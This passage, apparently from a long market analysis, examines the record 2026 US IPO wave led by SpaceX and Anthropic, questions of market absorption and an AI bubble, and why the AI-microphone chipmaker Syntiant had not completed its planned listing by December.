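It is less clear which listings the forecast included. The note names no companies, and its chart uses data from May, before SpaceX sold its shares. But the total must have included at least one very large deal, because US IPOs other than SpaceX's and Anthropic's came to only about $66 billion by mid-November. The strategists also work through the effects of an IPO by a company worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion, probably with SpaceX in mind and perhaps Anthropic or OpenAI too.

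The comparison with 2021 is harder to reconcile with other counts, as the table shows.

| What is counted | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US IPOs, according to J.P. Morgan's bankers | $152 billion | $162 billion by late August |
| US IPOs, according to Bloomberg | $195.2 billion | $160.6 billion by 19 August |
| US IPOs, according to Dealogic | – | $222.6 billion by 19 November |
| All US sales of shares and convertible bonds, according to J.P. Morgan's bankers | $458 billion | $430 billion by late August |

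The Bloomberg figures come from 凤凰网's *AI巨兽登场，要刷新全球IPO纪录* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Dealogic figure is the sum of the Nasdaq and New York Stock Exchange totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq’s 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026).

Both IPO totals for 2021 are far below $260 billion. The most likely explanation is that Gupta and Yoder included SPACs, shell companies that sell shares first and look for a business to buy afterwards. SPACs raised about as much as ordinary companies in 2021, and many counts leave them out.

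On either of the narrower counts, 2026 is the record year. In August, J.P. Morgan's bankers already put it ahead of 2021. Bloomberg's count was then still $35 billion below the 2021 total, but Anthropic's IPO alone would raise it to at least $242 billion.

Dealogic's total is oddly low, since J.P. Morgan's August figure plus Anthropic's IPO comes to $243 billion. Dealogic probably leaves out the Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix, because its shares already traded in Seoul and its American sale was therefore not strictly an IPO. Adding SK hynix's $26.5 billion and the $12.2 billion of extra shares that Anthropic sold at the closing brings the total to about $261 billion. If Dealogic did include SK hynix, adding only Anthropic's extra shares brings it to about $235 billion. Either total was close to J.P. Morgan's forecast with six weeks of the year left, though the forecast may have included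 SPACs, which these totals omit.

Most of the world's IPO money went to the United States. Investment Week's *Global IPO proceeds hit five-year high with 836 listings* (2026) cites the accounting firm PwC's worldwide total of $227.3 billion by early October. Subtracting J.P. Morgan's US total of $162 billion leaves roughly $65 billion for every other country, less than SpaceX alone raised. The two firms may count differently, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. China also had an AI boom, and La Tribune's *Introductions en Bourse* (2026) attributes a record first half to very large AI listings there and in the United States. In July the humanoid robot maker EngineAI was heading for a listing in Hong Kong, according to The Next Web. The Chinese listings must still have been much smaller than the biggest American ones.

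### The largest listings

| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount raised | Value of the company | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | Between April and early July | About $2 billion (estimate before the sale) | – | – |
| SpaceX | June | $75 billion, or $86.2 billion with extra shares | $2.1 trillion after the first day | About $1.95 trillion on 19 November |
| SK hynix | July | $26.5 billion | – | US shares nearly 30% dearer than the Seoul shares in late August |
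| Anthropic | 19 November | $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion with extra shares | $1.5 trillion at the IPO price | Closed 17% above the IPO price on the first day |

Most of the amounts and values come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Renaissance Capital made the Cerebras estimate in April.

The "extra shares" are ones that the banks may buy from the company at the IPO price, usually up to 15% of the offering. The banks normally buy them if the share price holds up. Headlines tend to leave these shares out, which matters when comparing SpaceX with Anthropic, because Anthropic's first figure of $81.3 billion was below SpaceX's final one. Anthropic (2026) puts its offering at $93.5 billion with the extra shares, so it holds the record with or without them.

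SpaceX's place in the table is debatable because it makes rockets and satellites. But it also owns xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, and investors treated its IPO as a way to invest in AI. Leaving it out reduces the combined total for these four companies by about two fifths.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first of the leading AI developers to list. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, but sold 980 million at $83, not counting the extra shares. It also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies at the same price. The $1.5 trillion valuation counts stock options and similar rights as if they were already shares. Without them, the valuation is about $1.1 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

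SK hynix was seeking $28 billion on the day Syntiant filed, and it raised about 5% less. Its American and Seoul shares represent the same company, so the premium on the American shares suggests that American investors will pay more for an AI chip stock than Korean investors will, or that moving shares between the two markets is difficult. Jack Atherton, Byun's colleague, wondered whether the premium would lead other Asian companies to list in the United States.

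OpenAI has not listed. AsiaOne reports that the company may do so as early as 2027.

Companies that were already public also raised large sums. Alphabet, Google's parent, announced $90 billion of fundraising in June, and Intel made the largest share sale ever by a listed company. Byun estimates that almost 60% of 2026's equity issuance came from AI or related industries. If that share holds for the United States, companies in those industries had raised about $250 billion there by late August, well before Anthropic listed.

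### Two companies and everyone else

SpaceX and Anthropic together raised $156.3 billion, excluding their extra shares, or 70% of Dealogic's total. With SK hynix added to both figures, the three largest deals account for 73%.

The other 104 IPOs raised about $66 billion, an average of roughly $640 million. The average would be about $530 million if Dealogic's total includes SpaceX's extra shares. A few large deals no doubt pull the average up, so a $300 million IPO by Syntiant would be ordinary for 2026. At $100 million, the lower of the two outside estimates, it would be small.

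Syntiant's IPO would account for 0.13% of Dealogic's total if it raised $300 million and 0.04% if it raised $100 million. The extra shares that Anthropic's banks bought were worth about 40 times the larger amount.

The record totals came from relatively few listings. In 2017, 155 companies listed on the two exchanges and raised $38 billion, according to EconoTimes. Almost a third fewer had listed in 2026 by 19 November, but they had raised nearly six times as much. Free Malaysia Today's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record US$160bil in 2026, says Goldman* (2026) reported Goldman Sachs's February forecast of 120 IPOs and $160 billion for the year. By mid-November, the money raised was 39% above that forecast, while the number of IPOs was still 14 short. Kalita was therefore accurate in placing Syntiant in a "string of AI-related IPOs", but the record totals are poor evidence of demand for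 companies like Syntiant.

### Why list in 2026?

No private investor can easily pay for the computing now planned to train and run large AI models. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing. It received $91.6 billion from its IPO and $26 billion from the private sale, which together would cover about 13% of that commitment.

Anthropic did not need the money to cover its current losses. AsiaOne reports an operating loss of only $567 million for the third quarter, on revenue of $17 billion. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that must be an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued bonds that convert into its shares, and such bonds become more costly on paper when the shares rise in value. A similar but much smaller effect probably widened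 Syntiant's first-quarter loss.

The whole industry has the same need for capital. Purcell, of the British bank Coutts, expected AI companies to spend over $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than twice what all US IPOs raised. Companies can borrow some of the money, but if a company's profits are uncertain, lenders will eventually want it to raise more equity.

Early investors also want their money back. Venture funds have to return cash to their own investors, and a private stake worth billions is hard to sell. Russell Investments (2026) expected very large IPOs to release some of this cash, though mostly to the few funds that had backed those companies. Private-equity firms have a similar motive. The companies they own make up about a third of US listings, according to the broker E*TRADE.

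This explains the timing of an IPO better than its size. Existing shareholders sold only 2% of the shares in Anthropic's offering, worth about $2 billion, and the company sold the rest. An IPO mainly helps early investors by creating a market where they can sell later. Byun notes that some companies now let them sell in stages, starting before the usual six months are up.

The third reason is that share prices are high, so a company can raise the same money by selling less of its ownership. The large companies in the S&P 500 index were worth over $65 trillion in June, about 55% more than in 2021. Atherton thought that investors had never been so willing "to buy the future", and warned that this opportunity might not last forever. Byun also mentioned practical changes, including private meetings with investors before a company commits to an IPO, strong demand from ordinary savers and quicker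 entry into share indexes, which forces index funds to buy the shares.

Syntiant has little use for data centres, so the first reason hardly applies to it. But it does need cash, and some of its investors have been waiting years for a listing. Because it owns low-margin microphone factories, it also has more reason than most companies to list while the word "AI" raises share prices.

### Could the market absorb so many shares?

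Investors need cash to buy new shares, and some will raise it by selling older ones. EPFR, which tracks money going into and out of funds, warned of this in June, shortly after Alphabet's announcement and just as SpaceX was selling its shares. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX, Alphabet Fundraisings Test Equity Demand as IPOs Loom* (2026) reports EPFR's view that further giant IPOs could leave less money for everything else.

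Several banks and advisers replied that the market is far bigger than the new supply of shares. According to Sri (2026), Yardeni Research called the fears overblown because it expected SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI to raise $200 billion in a US market worth $75.6 trillion. SpaceX and Anthropic alone have since raised $180 billion, but that is still about a quarter of 1% of the market.

Byun compares 2026 with 2021 by measuring IPOs as a percentage of the value of all US shares. By J.P. Morgan's count, the 2021 figure was about 0.26%, which would be a little over $200 billion in today's $80 trillion market. By 19 November, the 2026 figure was 0.28%, or 0.33% with SK hynix and Anthropic's extra shares. So the boom had passed the 2021 level even after allowing for the growth of the market, though not by an alarming amount.

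The second reply is that companies return cash to investors by buying back their own shares. Gupta and Yoder expected $1.5 trillion of these buybacks in 2026, nearly six times their figure for new issuance. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* puts buybacks at $1.2 trillion over twelve months and forecasts that companies will buy back only "slightly more" stock than they issue. UBS presumably counts more kinds of new shares, and its estimate is more cautious. The gap between buybacks and issuance could also shrink as AI spending grows. Alphabet, for years one of the biggest buyers of its own stock, sought money from investors in 2026.

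Shares that early investors sell later are a bigger uncertainty. Gupta and Yoder cite estimates that these and the IPOs together amount to about 1% of the market, or $650 billion. But SpaceX planned to sell only about 4.3% of its shares in the IPO, and Anthropic sold about 6%. The two companies were worth roughly $3.7 trillion on 19 November. If existing holders sold a fifth of the remaining shares within a year, those sales alone would total about $700 billion. The founders will probably keep most of their shares, and other holders can't all sell at once, so a sudden mass sale is unlikely. Steady selling could still hold down prices well into 2027.

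Both J.P. Morgan and Coutts add that giant IPOs have not been a reliable sign of a market peak. Gupta and Yoder found that the S&P 500 rose in the year after two thirds of the 25 largest IPOs in history, which is below its usual rate of roughly three years in four. Purcell reports losses after only about 20% of large IPOs. The two results probably differ because they are based on different sets of IPOs, and both sets are too small to prove much.

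The banks also have an interest in the answer, because J.P. Morgan worked on the SpaceX, SK hynix, Alphabet, Intel and Anthropic deals, and UBS worked on Anthropic's and is a lead bookrunner for Syntiant. Their arithmetic is sound but limited, and nothing in 2026 has contradicted it outright. But Bank of America's chief executive said in November that some smaller companies were delaying their offerings to let investors absorb Anthropic's, so the supply of cash evidently had some limit.

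### Is there an AI bubble?

The Bank of England has warned that the prices of AI shares look stretched and that the industry is relying more on debt. Investors are also worried about the debt, according to AsiaOne, because technology companies and data-centre operators have borrowed heavily to pay for chips, power and buildings. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that some of its computing suppliers depend on outside financing. If that financing became scarce or expensive, the computing it has ordered could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all.

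Another common worry is circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. In Anthropic's private share sale, for example, the buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which make chips or run data centres. They invested $26 billion, and some of it will return to them as revenue because Anthropic will spend much of its money on computing. Such deals can make sense for both sides, but if Anthropic did badly, its suppliers would lose both sales and some of the value of their Anthropic shares.

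The Bank's warning was about debt and high valuations, so arguments about the supply of shares, such as buybacks and the size of the market, don't answer it. A better reply is that AI companies have real and fast-growing revenue, whereas many of the internet companies that listed in 1999 had almost no sales. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year earlier, and was close to breaking even on operations. In September it had 11,900 customers spending at least $100,000 a year each, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025.

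Atherton also argues against a bubble by pointing out that profit forecasts had risen faster than share prices, so by August shares were cheaper relative to expected earnings than at the start of the year. But he adds that AI infrastructure spending was by far the main reason for the higher forecasts. A chipmaker's profits look solid while its customers build data centres with investors' money, but could fall quickly if investors stopped providing it. Low prices relative to such profits are therefore weak evidence that the shares are cheap.

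Atherton himself says that investors' confidence depends on AI developers' revenue continuing to grow, high rental prices for AI chips, and enough capital to keep building. Anthropic's finances show how much growth that requires. At the end of October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year, so its $1.5 trillion valuation was about 18 times revenue, compared with about 6 times for Ambiq. Its computing commitments equal eleven years of revenue at that rate. Cheaper models could make the growth harder to achieve. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 59% of executives at large companies planned to make more use of open-weight models, which a company can download and run itself.

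The Bank's warning seems better founded than EPFR's. Demand for AI is real, which makes a collapse like the one in 2000 less likely, but companies have made spending commitments that only several more years of very fast growth could justify. Investors could lose money on shares priced for that growth even if they are right about the technology.

Trading in November was also mixed. Chip and cloud shares had been falling for weeks over infrastructure costs, high valuations and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Investors still ordered several times as many Anthropic shares as were on offer. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first-day gain came as US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

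The price also swung widely that day, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17. That drop took about $260 billion off the company's value, some 400 times Syntiant's valuation in December 2024. Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading firm OANDA, warned that a lasting fall in Anthropic's shares could lead investors to mark down AI companies in general. Syntiant would be exposed to such a markdown even though it sells nothing to data centres, because any price much above the value of its microphone business depends on what investors will pay for AI.

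## What happened to smaller listings, and to Syntiant's, after July?

By early December 2026, news outlets and IPO trackers had reported no price range, sale, postponement or withdrawal for Syntiant. The company had looked ready to start selling shares in early September. By the end of that month, at least three other companies had postponed their IPOs because investors balked or would not pay what the sellers wanted.

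### A filing ready for September

Syntiant updated its S-1 with new financial results in the week of 31 August, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Weekly Recap* (2026). Few companies go public in late August, and the autumn season starts after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Week Ahead* (2026) of 4 September named Syntiant among up to eight companies that could start roadshows in the next few days. It also named Holtec, a nuclear equipment company that filed four days after Syntiant, as one of them.

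On 8 September, Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) predicted 40 to 70 more sizeable US IPOs by the end of the year. But Syntiant did not announce a price range that month, and Renaissance Capital still listed none for it on 6 October.

The updated results could also be used only for a limited time. IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown*, an article about the 2025 season, gives 12 November as the date when second-quarter results go stale for companies whose financial year ends in December. The same limit should have applied in 2026, so Syntiant would have needed third-quarter results to sell shares after about that date. On 24 November, Quartr still had only the figures to 30 June. If those were the latest in the filing, Syntiant could not have completed an IPO then without another amendment.

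None of this explains why Syntiant has not gone ahead. In July, Syntiant said the timing would depend on market conditions and the SEC's review, and either could have delayed the listing. It could also be raising money privately or talking to a buyer, though there is no evidence of that. A company that has never named a price range can delay without announcing it. Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO*, counted three official postponements in September and added that other companies had delayed informally.

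### From Lyntris to Iambic

| Company | Business | Planned offering | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyntris | Military sensors and communications | $492 million | Priced on 18 August, reportedly after a cut |
| SB Energy | Power for data centres | $5 billion (estimate) | Postponed in September |
| Holtec | Nuclear equipment | $2 billion (estimate) | Postponed in September |
| Oura | Smart rings | $2.0–2.2 billion | Postponed on 29 September |
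| Iambic Therapeutics | Drug discovery with AI | $150 million | Sold in full in mid-October |

Lyntris was the only sizeable company scheduled to list in its week in August. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Week Ahead* (2026) of 14 August put its planned market value at $2.4 billion and its order backlog at $923 million, more than double the backlog a year earlier. Even so, Lyntris reportedly had to cut the offering, and its shares fell on their first day. Lyntris (2026) announced the price unusually late, at 11:30 p.m.

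Goswami (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports in *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* that SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, and Holtec postponed their listings after investors balked. The two companies had little in common financially. SB Energy was reportedly aiming for a value of $50 billion, about 235 times its 2025 revenue of $213 million. It had an operating loss of almost four dollars for every dollar of sales, but pitched investors on a backlog of nearly half a trillion dollars in orders. Holtec made an operating profit of about 15 cents per dollar of sales, but its sales had fallen by a quarter in its latest financial year.

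Oura, whose rings track sleep and fitness, had much better results than either. In the nine months to June its revenue grew 74% to $1.21 billion and its net income reached $60.8 million, according to SGI News' *Oura Reveals Soaring Revenues in IPO Filing* (2026). It also got further than Syntiant has, naming a price range and collecting orders, but it postponed the sale before the SEC had declared its registration statement effective.

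Two weeks later, Iambic had no such trouble. It named a range of $15 to $17 a share on 8 October and sold 9.375 million shares at the $16 midpoint, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) prices IPO at $16, raising $150 million on Nasdaq* (2026), which reported the price on 15 October. Citigroup and BofA, two of Syntiant's three lead banks, worked on the sale. Iambic's listing shows that a small company pitching itself on AI could still list that autumn, and that the last stage, from naming a price range to setting the final price, can take as little as a week.

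Fewer companies listed overall, however. Nasdaq had 46 IPOs in the third quarter, down from 76 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026). Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, said in October that companies in some sectors were reconsidering when to list.

### How an IPO can have too many orders and still fail

Primack's source said that investors had ordered about five times as many shares as Oura was offering. But IPO orders do not bind investors until the sale and usually come with a price limit, so the total is a poor guide to how many shares investors would buy at the price the seller wants.

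Suppose that investors order 250 million shares in an IPO of 50 million, with these limits. (The numbers are invented, apart from the size of the offering and the $44 at the top of Oura's range.)

| Price per share | Shares investors would buy at that price |
|---|---|
| $44 | 40 million |
| $41 | 100 million |
| $38 | 250 million |

At $38 investors have ordered five times as many shares as are on offer, while at $44 the company can't sell them all. At $41 orders are twice the shares on offer, but this may overstate demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for often ask for more than they want. If every fund in the example has doubled its order, real demand at $41 is only 50 million shares. That would be just enough for the company to sell everything, but hardly anyone would be left to buy more when trading started, and the price would probably fall. Banks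 therefore want orders to exceed shares by a good margin at the final price.

The seller in the example can take $38 a share or wait. The difference between $38 and $44 is $300 million on 50 million shares, so waiting may look attractive even if the company is in no trouble.

Oura's owners had reason to hold out for a higher price. Existing shareholders were selling nearly three quarters of the shares in the offering, according to Associated Press' *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026). A company that needs money for a factory may accept a low price because a delay could cost it more than the discount, but an early investor can keep the stake instead. Some of Oura's shareholders could also have sold in February, in a $534 million buyout of existing shares, so they were presumably in less of a hurry.

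Oura also wanted a high price. In August, *Smart Ring Maker Oura Seeks Up to $3B in IPO* (Lipschultz and Gurman, 2026) reported that the offering could value the company at more than $16 billion. Oura later chose a price range with a midpoint of $42 a share, which valued it at $13.5 billion. It could have lowered the price to about $34 and still matched the $11 billion valuation private investors gave it in 2025. It chose not to, and its chief executive, Tom Hale, said the company had "the luxury of choosing our moment".

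### Why were buyers and sellers so far apart?

Nearly every failed IPO was priced too high, since almost any company can find buyers if its shares are cheap enough. That doesn't explain why sellers and buyers disagreed so much about a fair price in September.

Oura blamed uncertainty in the market, and Primack's source mentioned swings in bond yields and oil prices. Renaissance Capital, quoted by the Associated Press, said the third quarter was weak because the US central bank had started raising interest rates again, bond yields had jumped, and investors feared a slowdown in AI spending.

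Higher yields reduce what investors should pay for profits that are far away. If investors want a return of *r* per year, a dollar of profit in *n* years is worth

1 / (1 + *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

today. For a dollar ten years from now, that is 46 cents at a required return of 8% and 42 cents at 9%, a drop of about 9%. This affects Syntiant more than Oura, which already makes a profit. Syntiant's profits, if they come, are all in the future. Oil prices matter less directly to either company, though expensive oil can raise inflation and with it interest rates.

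Market conditions can't be the whole explanation, because Iambic sold its shares only two weeks after Oura gave up, and Anthropic's far larger sale succeeded in a weak market in November. On 8 September, Renaissance Capital's index of newly listed companies was up 15% for the year, still ahead of the S&P 500, so investors in recent IPOs had not generally done badly. Rising yields and falling share prices probably lowered the prices buyers would pay, while sellers were still thinking of the summer's prices.

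In *Why Oura really pulled its IPO*, Chittum (2026) reports that Wall Street experts suspected three other causes: Oura's valuation, insiders cashing out, and a threat from Apple. Insider selling can make it harder for buyers and sellers to agree on a price, because the sellers hold out for more, as they apparently did at Oura, and buyers wonder why people who know the company well want to sell.

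Insider selling does not seem to be a problem for Syntiant so far, since it plans to use the proceeds only for company purposes, such as research and debt repayment. Its preferred shares could still complicate the IPO, because such shares often convert automatically into common stock only if an IPO reaches a minimum price or size. If Syntiant's have such a condition, its investors could block an IPO that valued the company well below the $646.4 million of December 2024, or ask for extra shares in return for agreeing to it.

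The worry about Apple, which already sells watches that track sleep and exercise, is roughly similar to the threat Qualcomm poses to Syntiant's chips. But those chips bring in so little revenue that an ordinary fall in microphone prices would hurt Syntiant more than competition from Qualcomm would.

Valuation is the explanation that best fits Syntiant. Primack describes Oura's IPO as a test of whether investors would value a maker of wearable devices as a health-technology company or as a consumer electronics company. Investors could similarly value Syntiant as an AI company or as a microphone maker, and the gap between those two valuations is much larger. Its last private valuation, at about 2.4 times yearly revenue, is far below what SB Energy wanted and looks low for an AI company, though it looks high for a microphone maker.

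Shares in Ambiq, Syntiant's closest listed comparison, also fell 44% between its June share sale and mid-November. Investors who might have paid a high price for Syntiant in June because of Ambiq had much less reason to by November.

Goswami suggests instead that investors still wanted the leading AI companies but had become wary of smaller deals further down the supply chain. SoftBank's bond offering to pay for its investment in OpenAI seemed to attract healthy demand in the same week that its energy business had to wait. Anthropic's success two months later also fits this pattern.

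However, SB Energy's offering was an estimated $5 billion, while Iambic's was tiny. Much of SB Energy's and Holtec's expected growth depended on other companies continuing to build data centres, so a slowdown in AI spending would hurt both. It would hardly affect Syntiant's sales, and the company could reasonably tell investors that its customers will still need microphones if data-centre construction slows. But that argument draws attention to the microphones, which is awkward for a company that wants to sell itself as an AI business.

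Mujalovic, of the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, told ION Analytics (2026) in September that the market was "generally open, but not for all industries". The evidence suggests that Syntiant could probably have listed at some price, but perhaps not one its owners would accept.

### What a delay costs Syntiant

Syntiant can't wait as comfortably as Oura. It had $42.7 million in cash at the end of March and has been using perhaps $3 million to $4 million a month. Unless it has cut its losses or raised money since, it would have had roughly $11 million to $19 million left by early December. That estimate excludes the price of the two audio companies it bought in June and any spending on its Penang factory. Lenders often require unprofitable companies to keep a minimum cash balance, so Syntiant could have to act before the money runs out.

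Interest on the loan from Knowles is a minor cost of waiting, at about $65,000 a month, but the dividends on preferred shares could matter much more. At the early 2026 rate, a six-month delay would add about $10.6 million in dividends. If Syntiant has to pay the added dividends in common shares when it lists, they would amount to about 1.6% of the company at its last private valuation, but more than 6% if investors valued it at $165 million. If the dividends lapse at the IPO instead, they add nothing to the cost of the delay.

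Syntiant should be able to use its third-quarter results for an IPO until about mid-February 2027. After that, it would need audited accounts for all of 2026, which companies often don't finish until March. On the less favourable cash estimate, Syntiant would run out of money around the end of February. It therefore has good reason either to list by mid-February or to arrange private funding before then.

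Syntiant's weak position would also affect the terms of that private funding. Potential investors can see its cash balance and losses in the S-1, and each update will show less cash unless the business improves. They could ask for a lower valuation, higher dividends or a claim that ranks ahead of the existing preferred shares. Buyers in a later IPO would bear part of that cost.

Waiting could still help Syntiant if its results improve. Its loss narrowed in the second quarter, and two more quarters of progress would make a better case than one. The StepX Neo phone won't provide much of that progress by itself. Syntiant gets very little of the phone's price, which Jon Peddie Research gives as ¥3,999, or about $597. At no more than 26 cents each, the six microphones bring in at most $1.56 per phone. A million phones would add less than $1.6 million in microphone sales, plus whatever StepFun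 pays for the NDP120s.

A smaller IPO may be more practical. If Syntiant raised $150 million, as Iambic did, it could pay its banks and Knowles and still cover more than three and a half years of losses. The new investors would get about 19% of the company at the December 2024 valuation, or almost half at a $165 million valuation.
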